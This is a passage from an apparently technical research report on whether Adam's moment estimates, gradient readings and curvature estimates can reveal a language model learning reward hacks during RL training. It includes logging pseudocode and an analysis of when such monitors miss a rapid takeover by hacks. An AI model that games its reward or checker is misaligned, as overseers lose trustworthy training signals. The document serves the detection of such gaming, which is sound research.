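The extreme case is a policy that replaces honest solutions with hacks while the checker accepts nearly everything. Moya and colleagues derived how fast such a replacement proceeds under exact gradient ascent. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers, then

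$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = p(1-p)\left[(\bar s_H - \bar s_C)\cdot(\bar s_C - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_C\rVert^2\right]$$

The three $\bar s$ vectors are the average directions that favour hacks, correct answers and rejected answers, and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The first term is positive when the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term grows with $q$, so an increase in hacking can lead to further increases. The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks both terms as acceptance approaches 100%. The reward then barely moves the policy towards or away from hacking, and any further drift towards hacking must have another cause, such as sampling noise or another term in the training objective.

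In the simplest case, the policy chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with a separate parameter for each. The equation reduces to $(1-p)(p_H - p_C)$, where $p_H$ and $p_C$ are the probabilities of the hack and the correct answer, so the more probable of the two becomes more probable relative to the other. With probabilities of 0.3 for the hack, 0.2 for the correct answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the gradients are 0.15, 0.10 and −0.25. If the correct answer had probability 0.3 and the hack 0.2, the same three gradients would result, but the policy would be shifting toward the correct answer instead of the hack.

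A batch also mixes many questions at different stages, which blurs the pattern. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no gradient on a typical draw, and 11.2% would yield none at any group size, because the model had solved them in all of its 64 recorded attempts or in none. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that during actual GRPO training on mathematics, rewards differed within an average of 45.8% of groups for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53.4% for a 4-billion-parameter one. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes training in which 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point.

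Ordinary learning constantly moves questions in and out of this silent portion. Ellison and colleagues give the example of one question whose success rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and another whose rate rises from 0.55 to 0.92. In groups of eight, the chance of differing rewards rises from 34% to 83% for the first question and falls from 99% to 49% for the second. A monitor that receives only the batch average can't distinguish the two cases.

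The size of this rise also depends on the algorithm. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and draws replacements. Among the groups it keeps, the average multiplier at group size eight is 0.33 when $p$ is 0.01 and 0.47 when $p$ is 0.5, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 instead of eighteen. Most of the evidence is then in the number of discarded groups, which $m$ and $v$ don't record. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, which squares the multiplier and makes the rise larger.

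### What could break the symmetry

These calculations assume rewards of 0 or 1, independent attempts with the same success rate, no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the first update on a fresh batch, before clipping has any effect. Clipping and Adam's division by $\sqrt{v}$ change the size and direction of the step, but they have the same effect on a hack as on a correct answer with the same gradients and rewards.

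For the gradient's size to rise and fall with the multiplier, the difference $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ must also keep roughly the same length. This length may be the most promising place to look for a difference between hacks and skills. A hack is often a fixed trick that works on many questions, so the successful attempts may all push the parameters in nearly the same direction. The average of four vectors of length 1 has length 1 if they all point the same way, but only 0.5 if they are at right angles to one another. If honest solutions vary more than hacks, learning a hack would produce larger gradients at the same success rate. But honest work can also be repetitive, as when a model learns the answer format that the checker requires.

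Timing could differ for a similar reason. A trick that defeats the checker everywhere might raise the success rate on thousands of questions at once, while a mathematical skill may spread gradually from easy problems to hard ones. The average gradient over a batch would then spike more sharply for the hack. A penalty for moving away from the starting model adds another difference if hacked answers look less like that model's usual output. This penalty affects the gradient even for groups whose rewards are all equal.

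The reliable way to get information about the goal into the gradients is to include it in the reward. Li and colleagues studied training in which a stronger check, which takes more resources to run, audits some of the accepted answers. Suppose acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, and that four of eight attempts are accepted hacks and the other four are rejected. If the audit catches all four hacks and sets their reward to 0, every reward is equal and the group gives no gradient. If it sets their reward to −1, every advantage changes sign and training pushes against the hack. In both cases, $m$ and $v$ would depend on which answers were hacks. But anyone who runs such audits can count the hacks without looking at the optimizer's state.

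## Recording Adam's moments and computing readings from them

If a change of goal leaves a trace in the gradients, detecting it depends on when a monitor reads the optimizer's state and how it averages the values. Training code usually logs one gradient norm per step. The other readings need a little more code, and several are easy to compute incorrectly.

### Seven readings

Each formula applies to one tensor (a single weight matrix or vector) at a time, because gradient sizes differ greatly between layers. "Mean" is the average over the tensor's entries.

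| Reading | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of $m$ | $\sqrt{\text{mean}(\hat m_t^2)}$ | Larger gradients, or gradients that agree from step to step |
| Size of $v$ | $\sqrt{\text{mean}(\hat v_t)}$ | Larger gradients, whether or not they agree |
| Effective learning rate | $\alpha/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$ for each parameter | Shrinking gradients, or a higher learning rate |
| Squared-gradient ratio | $\sqrt{\text{mean}(g_t^2/\hat v_t)}$ | Gradients that have just grown |
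| Signal to noise | $\hat m_t^2/\hat v_t$ for each parameter | Gradients that agree over the last ten or so steps |
| Cosine with the new gradient | $\dfrac{g_t\cdot m_{t-1}}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert m_{t-1}\rVert}$ | A new gradient that points the same way as recent ones |
| Relative update size | $\left\lVert \dfrac{\alpha\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}\right\rVert \Big/ \lVert\theta_{t-1}\rVert$ | A higher learning rate, gradients that agree, or smaller weights |

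Summing $v$ over a tensor gives exactly the running average of that tensor's squared gradient norm. Anyone who logged the norm at every step can therefore compute this sum afterwards, for any decay rate, without having stored $v$. The additional information in $v$ is how gradient size is spread among individual parameters.

Larger batches also reduce the size of $v$ by averaging out noise. When noise dominates, as *Two Clocks* (2026) assumes for reinforcement learning with checkable answers, quadrupling the batch halves the size of $v$ and doubles the effective learning rates, with no change in the policy. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that gradient norms can also grow without limit as the random variation in a policy's actions shrinks to zero.

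Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) found in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* that the squared-gradient ratio from AdaFactor, an earlier optimizer by Shazeer and Stern, often jumps shortly before the loss does. The ratio stays near 1 while $v$ is up to date. Because $v_t$ already includes the current gradient, the ratio can't exceed $1/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, which is about 32 at a decay rate of 0.999 but only 4.5 at 0.95. Dividing by the previous step's $v$ instead removes this ceiling.

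When gradients are pure noise, the signal-to-noise reading averages about $(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$, or 0.053 at the default $\beta_1$, rather than zero. For a perfectly steady gradient it is 1. The reading can exceed 1 at decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, though not when the two rates are equal. In *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found values above 1 in 3.7% of entries early in the training of a 160-million-parameter model.

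Zhou and colleagues mostly studied equal decay rates of 0.90 to 0.95. At those rates, the distribution of this reading across the network stayed close to the pure-noise prediction in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it hardly changed between early and late training. A network-wide histogram would therefore probably look normal in a hacking run too, unless the change affected a large share of the parameters. When they set both rates to 0.999, the histogram changed even during ordinary pretraining. The share of parameters with $m^2/v$ above 0.001 fell from 69% in the first half-billion tokens to 21% after ten billion, compared with 16% for pure noise.

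The cosine may be more useful. *Do We Need Adam?* measured it at step 50 of two runs on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and got 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning but −0.007 in GRPO. Because the GRPO value is near zero, the cosine could rise visibly if a newly found trick pushes the parameters the same way batch after batch. Learning a new answer format could have the same effect.

Relative update size normally varies little because Adam divides out the gradient's overall size. A typical entry moves by about $0.23\alpha$ when gradients are unrelated from step to step and by $\alpha$ when they are constant. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) points out that when $\epsilon$ is small, this normalization also counteracts any shrinking of the gradients.

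### Reading the state during a training step

The training code should log the gradient before and after clipping. Clipping scales down the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds a set maximum, and Adam receives only the scaled version. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a maximum of 1.0, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) used 0.1. If the gradient's norm exceeds the maximum at every step, the sum of $v$ over the whole network settles at the maximum squared, however large the raw gradients become.

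Computing the cosine requires the clipped gradient and $m_{t-1}$, the value of $m$ before the optimizer's step. *Do We Need Adam?* saved the gradient just before the step and $m$ just after it, then recovered the old average as $m_{t-1} = (m_t - (1-\beta_1)g_t)/\beta_1$. Using the unclipped gradient in that formula can make the cosine badly wrong. If clipping shrinks every gradient tenfold and successive gradients are unrelated, the true cosine is zero, but the cosine computed from the recovered average is about −0.97. Reading $m$ before the step avoids the subtraction.

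Large runs split the optimizer's state across GPUs (sharding). Each GPU should compute sums of squares and dot products for its own part, and the monitor should add those sums before taking roots or ratios. For example, if two halves of a tensor have norms of 3 and 4, the whole has a norm of 5. Counts in fixed histogram bins can also be added across GPUs, but medians can't. Reading a single GPU takes less work but is riskier. *Do We Need Adam?* used one GPU's data, which covered 430 million parameters, about a quarter of the model. Zhou and colleagues pooled data from both GPU processes in a check on an 8-billion-parameter model.

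Summaries also take much less storage than the full state. At 4 bytes per value, $m$ and $v$ take 13.6 GB for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so saving both at every step of a 270-step run would take 3.7 TB. Ten readings for each of 300 tensors take about 12 kB per step. It is reasonable to log these readings at every update, because a jump may last only a few updates, and to save histograms every ten updates. The full state can be saved less often, at checkpoints, which usually include it anyway so that training can resume.

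```
for each optimizer update:
    combine gradients across GPUs; undo any loss scaling
    log norm(g) for each tensor
    clip g; log the clipping factor
    for each tensor:                  # m and v do not yet include g
        log cosine(g, m)
        log sqrt(mean(g² / v̂)) over entries with v̂ > 0
        w = norm(θ)
    optimizer.step()
    for each tensor:                  # m and v now include g
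        log sqrt(mean(m̂²)) and sqrt(mean(v̂))
        log norm(α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)) / w
        log share of entries with √v̂ ≤ ε
    every 10 updates:
        save histograms of α / (√v̂ + ε) and m̂² / v̂
    at each checkpoint:
        save m and v in full
```

The log should also record each update's position among the updates made on the same batch of attempts, because PPO-style clipping removes some tokens from later updates. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes making 16 rounds of updates per batch.

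### How long the averages remember

Suppose the gradients change abruptly and stay changed. After $n$ updates, the new gradients make up a share $1-\beta^n$ of the weight in a running average with decay rate $\beta$. After fifty updates, that share is 5% for $\beta = 0.999$ and 92% for $\beta = 0.95$.

| Decay rate | Updates until half the weight is new | New share after 10 | After 50 | After 200 |
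|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (usual for $m$) | 7 | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.999 (default for $v$) | 693 | 1% | 5% | 18% |

All three slower rates occur in reinforcement learning on language models. The default in VeRL, a widely used training framework, is 0.999. The confidence-calibration study used 0.99, and *MiniMax-M1* and Bailey and colleagues used 0.95.

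After fifty updates at 0.999, the new gradients hold only about 5% of the weight in $v$, but they can still move it noticeably if they grow. If gradients triple, their squares grow ninefold and $v$ rises by 39%. If they vanish instead, $v$ falls by only 5%. With this setting, $v$ would barely show the drop in gradients that follows once a hack earns the reward almost every time.

Early in a run, Adam's bias correction gives recent gradients more weight. If the change comes at step 100, gradients from after the change make up 35% of $\hat v$ by step 150, even with a decay rate of 0.999. Researchers usually date hacking in batches of attempts, but the averages decay with each optimizer update, so updates have to be converted to batches. With 16 updates per batch, half the weight comes from gradients after the change within about 43 batches at a decay rate of 0.999, and within less than one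 batch at 0.95.

Hacking can take over faster than that. In the run with leaked answers that Wang, Pham and colleagues followed, 92% of responses were hacks by step 20, which leaves almost no honest training to use as a baseline. The stock closing phrase in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments took hold after about 90 steps.

In a slower case, Bailey and colleagues trained one model to invent practice theorems for another to prove. In a run without a judge of problem quality, the first model learned to earn its reward with convoluted statements. The share of statements whose conclusions joined alternatives with "or" rose to over 80% within about 200 rounds. At a decay rate of 0.95, $v$ could easily track such a gradual change. But each reading would differ little from the one before, so to detect the change, the monitor would need to compare readings with a fixed baseline from early in the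 run.

Only some readings can give early warning of a takeover that happens within tens of steps. The raw gradient norm, the squared-gradient ratio and the cosine all change in the same update as the gradients, and $m$ follows within about ten updates. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the size of $v$ and the effective learning rates will usually show a rapid takeover only after it has happened. A slow $v$ does help the squared-gradient ratio, because it preserves the old level for comparison. If gradients triple and stay there, the ratio is still 2.5 after fifty updates with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, but has fallen back to 1.04 with $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

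Even an instant response gives no lead time unless the gradients change before the behaviour does.

### One effective learning rate, and what ε does to it

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, use a single number for the effective learning rate in a problem with one parameter, but point out that a single number stops making sense in many dimensions, where $\hat v$ has a separate value for each parameter.

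Averaging effective learning rates makes the problem worse, because it gives the most weight to parameters that receive almost no gradient. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, a parameter has an effective rate of about 1 if its $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is $10^{-6}$, and about 100 if its $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is practically zero. If 99% of parameters are of the first kind and 1% are of the second, the average is about 2, and half of it comes from the 1%. If that 1% began to receive ordinary gradients, the average would halve, even though nothing had changed for the other 99%.

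The rate of 100 in this example is the maximum. When $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the denominator is approximately $\epsilon$, so the effective learning rate stays near $\alpha/\epsilon$ even as the gradients change. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) shows that on its first step, Adam with a large $\epsilon$ behaves like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of $\alpha/\epsilon$, while with a tiny $\epsilon$, only the sign of each gradient matters.

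*Do We Need Adam?* used these same two settings for GRPO. At step 50, the effective rates ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most between 1 and 10. The top of that range is exactly the ceiling. Most parameters were well below it, with $\sqrt{v}$ between about $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. (The position of $\epsilon$ matters here. Adding it to $v$ inside the square root, a common slip, would put the ceiling at 0.01.)

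Gradients can be far smaller than this. *MiniMax-M1* reports magnitudes from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, most of them below $10^{-14}$, and only weak correlation between successive gradients. With the default $\epsilon$, a parameter with steady gradients of $10^{-14}$ would move by a millionth of the learning rate at each step. MiniMax found that VeRL's default settings could prevent training from converging, and chose an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-15}$ along with the shorter memory for $v$. With that $\epsilon$, the same parameter would move by 91% of the learning rate. Because gradient sizes differ so much, an alarm threshold based on absolute values of $m$ or $v$ is unlikely to carry over from one training system to another.

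The problem also varies within a network. In a 20-million-parameter language model with $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$, Zhou and colleagues found $\sqrt{v}$ at or below $\epsilon$ for 11–21% of entries in the embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors, and for 9–19% in the output layer. The share was close to zero in the layers between. These were pretraining runs, but comparing $\sqrt{v}$ with $\epsilon$ takes little enough compute to include in any monitor. A tenfold jump in the gradient makes the step ten times larger where $\epsilon$ dominates but increases it much less elsewhere, so the same change can look different from layer to layer.

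A monitor can still recover useful readings in this regime because the squared-gradient ratio, the signal-to-noise reading and the cosine don't contain $\epsilon$. Given the same gradients, Adam's averages don't depend on $\epsilon$ either, so *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different $\varepsilon$* (2026) could recompute a run's updates with another value during the run. The recomputed updates show what Adam would have done with those gradients, but a run that used the other value would have followed a different path and produced different gradients.

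### LoRA, plain SGD and Muon

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$. Only $B$ and $A$ have entries in $m$ and $v$. At rank 32, the setting in the confidence-calibration study, the adapters for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix have 262,144 parameters, 1.6% as many as the matrix, so it is practical to save their full state often.

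The readings are harder to interpret, though, because each adapter matrix's gradient depends on the other matrix. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradient is $GA^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G$ for $A$. LoRA usually starts with $B$ at zero, so $A$ has no gradient at first, and its gradients then grow as $B$ does. That growth raises the squared-gradient ratio for $A$ even if the policy's goal hasn't changed. The best measure of update size is the change in the product $BA$ relative to $W$. The calibration study also used a version of AdamW that stores its averages in 8 bits. A monitor would have to convert them back before computing readings, and rounding may hide small changes.

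Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) stores neither average. The gradient norm is still available, and its running average gives the size of $v$. Computing the cosine requires storing $m$ separately, which takes 4 bytes per parameter. Update size is more informative than under Adam because each step is the learning rate times the gradient. The set of parameters that change is also small enough to store. Over a full run on an 8-billion-parameter model, *Do We Need Adam?* found that SGD changed about 0.01% of parameters by more than $10^{-5}$, compared with about 9% for AdamW.

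Muon keeps a running total of gradients for each weight matrix, $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + g_t$, but no second moment (*NorMuon*, 2025). It then replaces $M$ with a nearly orthogonal matrix, whose singular values (its strengths in different directions) are all roughly equal. The norm of $M$ and its cosine with the new gradient can still be computed. At $\mu = 0.9$, a steady gradient makes $M$ ten times as large as Adam's $m$, so the two norms aren't directly comparable. The singular values of $M$ before the replacement could also show whether recent gradients have concentrated in a few directions.

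Under Muon, however, the size of an update carries almost no information about the gradients. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the typical size of each entry in an update as roughly the learning rate divided by the square root of the matrix's input width. They trained language models to do household tasks in a simulated environment, and at the higher of two learning rates, Muon's updates were 3.53 times as large as AdamW's. That gap came from the learning rate and Muon's scaling rule, so a monitor calibrated on AdamW would give wrong readings from the first step.

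Muon is no longer rare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pretrained with it, although a model's reinforcement-learning stage may use a different optimizer.

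## Estimating curvature during training

Adam doesn't store curvature, but a monitor can approximate it from $v$, which Adam already computes, or measure it with extra passes through the network. One reason to estimate curvature is that, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, reward hacking often corresponds to sharp maxima of the reward, where small changes to an answer change its score a lot.

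Curvature has the same basic limits as the gradients, because Moya and colleagues' theorem also covers the Hessian. In the mouse example with the cheese always in the corner, the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker have the same gradients and the same Hessian.

### Fisher information and why $v$ differs from it

Fisher information measures how strongly a policy's behaviour depends on its parameters. It is the matrix

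$$F = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)^\top\right]$$

Each diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix $F$ is the average squared slope of an action's log-probability with respect to one parameter, with the actions drawn from the policy itself. A small parameter step $\delta$ changes the policy by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) models this quantity to anticipate unstable updates.

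Kingma and Ba described $v$ as an approximation to the Fisher diagonal. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) explains why the approximation is rough. The Fisher diagonal averages the squares of single-example gradients, but Adam squares the batch's average gradient, which can make $v$ smaller by a factor of about the batch size. Also, $v$ averages over many training steps, so it mixes gradients computed at different parameter values, whereas the Fisher is defined at a single set of values.

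To test whether these differences matter, Li, Dangel and colleagues substituted $v$ for the Fisher in six procedures that rely on estimates of which parameters are important, such as merging fine-tuned models and pruning a network. Overall, $v$ worked about as well as the Fisher, though it did better in one merging experiment and slightly worse in pruning. It always beat a simple method that used neither. Computing the Fisher took up to 14 hours, while loading $v$ took less than a second.

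The substitute, $v$, did worse when its absolute size mattered or when it averaged over only a few recent steps. One test trained a network on a series of image-recognition tasks and used the Fisher to protect what the network had already learned. Accuracy was 76.0% with the Fisher and 75.3% with a rescaled $v$, but only 61.5% without rescaling. With a decay rate of 0.95, which shortens the averaging period and is used in some reinforcement-learning runs, accuracy was 72.8%. None of the six procedures involved reinforcement learning, and they mostly used $v$ to compare parameters after training. For a monitor to work, changes in $v$ must track changes in the Fisher during a run, which is a harder requirement.

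These comparisons used the empirical Fisher, an approximation to the Fisher that uses the labels in the training data instead of labels drawn from the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) had argued in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that it doesn't generally capture curvature. Suppose a model's only parameter $\theta$ is also its prediction, and its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-y)^2$. The Hessian and the true Fisher are both 1 everywhere, but the empirical Fisher is $(\theta-y)^2$, which falls from 4 to 0.01 as the error shrinks from 2 to 0.1. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that methods based on the empirical Fisher may work because they adapt to gradient noise.

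In reinforcement learning, the policy samples its own actions, so the source of the labels is less of a problem. But the advantage multiplies each gradient, so $v$ also includes the squared advantage. For example, suppose a policy with one parameter $w$ chooses a rewarded action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ and otherwise earns nothing. The loss is the negative of the expected reward, and the advantage is the reward minus $p$. The last column shows the results when the advantage is also divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, as in GRPO, assuming large groups.

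| $p$ | Fisher | Curvature of the loss | Mean squared gradient, one attempt | Same, with GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.072 | 0.066 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.97 |

As the policy's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the Fisher information falls by almost two-thirds. The squared gradient hardly changes, but it nearly triples when advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, as in GRPO. The curvature of the loss is negative while the policy is still bad at the task.

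Changes in the rewards can also move $v$ while the policy and its Fisher information stay the same. If a designer doubles every reward and the algorithm doesn't normalize advantages, $v$ eventually quadruples. Under GRPO, the squared advantages average 1 in a group with mixed results and 0 in a group where every result is the same. If a stricter checker cuts the share of mixed groups from a half to a tenth, the average squared advantage falls to a fifth of its earlier value.

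A better estimate of the Fisher takes one extra backward pass. Li, Dangel and colleagues cite a result by Lin and colleagues which implies that the squared batch gradient times the batch size is an unbiased estimate of the Fisher diagonal when the model samples its own labels. Fresh attempts from the current policy meet that condition. A monitor could set every advantage to 1, run the backward pass again, square the resulting gradient and multiply it by the number of attempts. The estimate from one batch is very noisy for each parameter, but much less noisy when averaged over a tensor.

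### Hessian-vector products

The Fisher describes how sensitive the policy is, and ignores the reward. Measuring the curvature of the loss requires the Hessian, or at least its effect on chosen directions. A Hessian-vector product multiplies the Hessian by a vector $u$ without writing the matrix down. The code computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $u$, and differentiates again:

$$Hu = \nabla_\theta\left(\nabla_\theta L \cdot u\right)$$

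Power iteration uses these products to find the sharpness. It starts with a random $u$, computes $Hu$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each product stretches $u$ most in the direction of greatest curvature, so $u$ turns that way. For the loss $5x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, which has a sharpness of 10, starting with equal parts $x$ and $y$ gives an estimate of 5.5 at first, 9.91 after one product and 9.999 after two. The estimate improves more slowly when the two largest eigenvalues are close together. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative in reinforcement learning, so the monitor should log its sign.

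Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* why curvature is difficult to estimate for large models. Iterative methods can take hundreds of Hessian-vector products and may not converge, and fast attention code such as FlashAttention typically lacks the second derivatives that these products need. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) got around the missing derivatives by switching to a plainer attention routine for its measurements, and reused the same batches so that the results were comparable. Reusing batches works less well in reinforcement learning, because attempts by an old policy don't represent the current policy's behavior. If fresh attempts are used instead, some of the variation between measurements will be sampling noise.

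*Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces computation by measuring curvature only within the space that recent policy gradients span. The method computes one product per direction, then finds the eigenvalues of a small matrix. It misses any high-curvature direction outside that space. However, *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) found that gradients in PPO and SAC lay largely within the 100 directions of highest curvature, so recent gradients are a reasonable place to look for high curvature.

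Kalra and colleagues avoid second derivatives altogether. They take the update that the optimizer is about to make and try it at different learning rates, doubling or halving until they have bracketed the point where the loss starts to increase, then narrowing the range with a binary search. If the loss first increases at a learning rate of $\alpha_c$, the critical sharpness is $2/\alpha_c$. The search usually takes five or six forward passes, and they used it on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. For a quadratic loss with gradient $g$ and update direction $d$, it gives

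$$\frac{d^\top H d}{d^\top g}$$

Critical sharpness is the curvature along the step, which can be much lower than the sharpness. In the example above, the gradient at the point $(0, 1)$ is entirely along $y$, so the critical sharpness for plain gradient descent is 1 there, although the sharpness is 10.

In reinforcement learning, the forward passes could rescore attempts from the current batch, so the search wouldn't need new attempts. But it should use the batch that produced the gradient. *Do We Need Adam?* found almost no correlation between $m$ and the next gradient in GRPO, so on a different batch the planned update might increase the loss at even the smallest learning rate, which would make the critical sharpness infinite.

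*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses another substitute for sharpness, based on perturbing the model. On a 14-million-parameter model, where the true sharpness could be computed, the substitute tracked it closely through pretraining.

### Preconditioned sharpness

Adam gives each parameter its own step size, so the curvature that limits it is that of the rescaled Hessian. The preconditioned sharpness is

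$$\lambda_{\max}\left(P^{-1/2} H P^{-1/2}\right), \qquad P = \mathrm{diag}\left(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ means the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration still works, with $u$ rescaled before and after each product.

The rescaled curvature can change even when the loss surface doesn't. In the example above, suppose $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 10 for $x$ and 1 for $y$. The rescaled curvature is then 1 in both directions. If $y$ receives almost no gradient for a long time and its $\sqrt{\hat v}$ decays to 0.01, its rescaled curvature rises to 100.

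| Estimate | Extra work per reading | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | None | Past squared gradients, including the effect of advantages |
| Fisher diagonal | One backward pass | How sensitive the policy is to each parameter |
| Critical sharpness | Five or six forward passes | Curvature of the loss along the update |
| Curvature among recent gradients | One Hessian-vector product per direction | Curvature of the loss where training has been moving |
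| Sharpness, raw or preconditioned | Up to hundreds of Hessian-vector products | The steepest direction, whether or not training uses it |

None of these describes the whole neighbourhood of a solution, which the local learning coefficient tries to do.

### How the learning rate sets the curvature

When plain gradient descent trains a network on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and then hovers there. Researchers call this the edge of stability. For a quadratic loss, training diverges if the sharpness is above $2/\alpha$. At a learning rate of 0.25 the limit is 8, so the loss with a sharpness of 10 diverged. A neural network's loss isn't quadratic, and the oscillations that begin at the limit usually move the parameters to a flatter region instead.

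Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, explains why training ends up at this value. If a step has length $\lVert d\rVert$ and the average curvature along it is $r$, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L = -\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{2\alpha}\,(2-\alpha r)$$

The loss can't fall forever, so the sum of these changes is limited. If the optimizer keeps taking sizeable steps, the factor $2-\alpha r$ must average near zero, so the average of $r$ must be near $2/\alpha$.

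Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found the same behaviour in Adam, but with preconditioned sharpness and a higher limit:

$$\frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{\alpha(1-\beta_1)}$$

At the default $\beta_1$ of 0.9, the limit on the preconditioned sharpness is $38/\alpha$. The raw sharpness usually kept rising after the preconditioned sharpness had levelled off, because $v$ adapts. When the preconditioned sharpness crosses the limit, the parameters start to oscillate and the gradients grow. At small learning rates, the larger gradients raise $v$, which shrinks the steps and brings the preconditioned sharpness back below the limit. The gradients then shrink and the cycle repeats. At larger learning rates, the parameters may move to a flatter region. Brief jumps in $v$ and the squared-gradient ratio can therefore be a normal part of training near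 the limit.

The learning-rate schedule also changes the curvature. In small language models that Kalra and colleagues trained with AdamW, preconditioned sharpness fell as the learning rate warmed up, stayed level while it was constant, and rose as it decayed. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold could therefore raise an alarm near the end of every such run. Dividing each reading by the stability limit, $38/\alpha$, removes much of this effect. Weight decay also shifts the limit, but negligibly at the learning rates typical of reinforcement learning on language models.

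The ratio still depends on the training setup. Cohen and colleagues found that preconditioned sharpness stayed below the limit when batches were small. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small image classifier with 13 optimizers on full batches and compared the level where curvature settled with the predicted limit. The ratio ranged from 0.79 to 21.07. The highest value came from AdaGrad, an older optimizer that accumulates all past squared gradients. Even for plain gradient descent, the ratio ranged from 0.90 to 1.62, depending on the learning rate. The median was 0.96 for Adam and 0.97 for AdamW, so the formula works well for them, at least with full batches.

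*The Road Taken* attributes the mismatch to measuring curvature in the steepest direction when the optimizer may be moving in another. Measuring curvature along the actual update removed most of the differences between optimizers. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring Adam's preconditioned curvature along the gradient. This curvature stayed near the limit even when the preconditioned sharpness was well above it, and the sharpness rose that high mostly when $\beta_1$ was small. They also found that successive full-batch gradients near the edge repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions. A strongly negative cosine between the new gradient and $m$ would therefore suggest that training has reached the edge, which is a more ordinary explanation than a change in the policy's goal.

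Some reinforcement-learning runs may never get close to the edge of stability. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), Lee and Lee varied the learning rate from $10^{-7}$ to 1 and found that sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate only at the highest rates. At lower rates, different optimizers produced almost the same sharpness curve, whose shape depended on the network. They did not test Adam. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, as in the *DeepSeekMath* run, Adam's limit is 38 million. A rise in curvature is somewhat more informative if the run stays far below its limit, because the limit can't explain the rise.

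### Curvature in reinforcement learning

*Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca, 2023) reports an early test on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The experiments used gradient descent with and without momentum, but not Adam. They covered DQN, which trains a network to predict the future reward of each action, and C51, which predicts the whole distribution of that reward.

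The results depended on the algorithm and the data. When DQN learned offline, from a fixed record of a million game steps, its sharpness rose to the limit and hovered there. When it learned online, from its own play, its sharpness levelled off below the limit. The loss became less stable in both cases. C51 showed no clear edge of stability, since its sharpness usually stayed below the limit offline but went far above it online.

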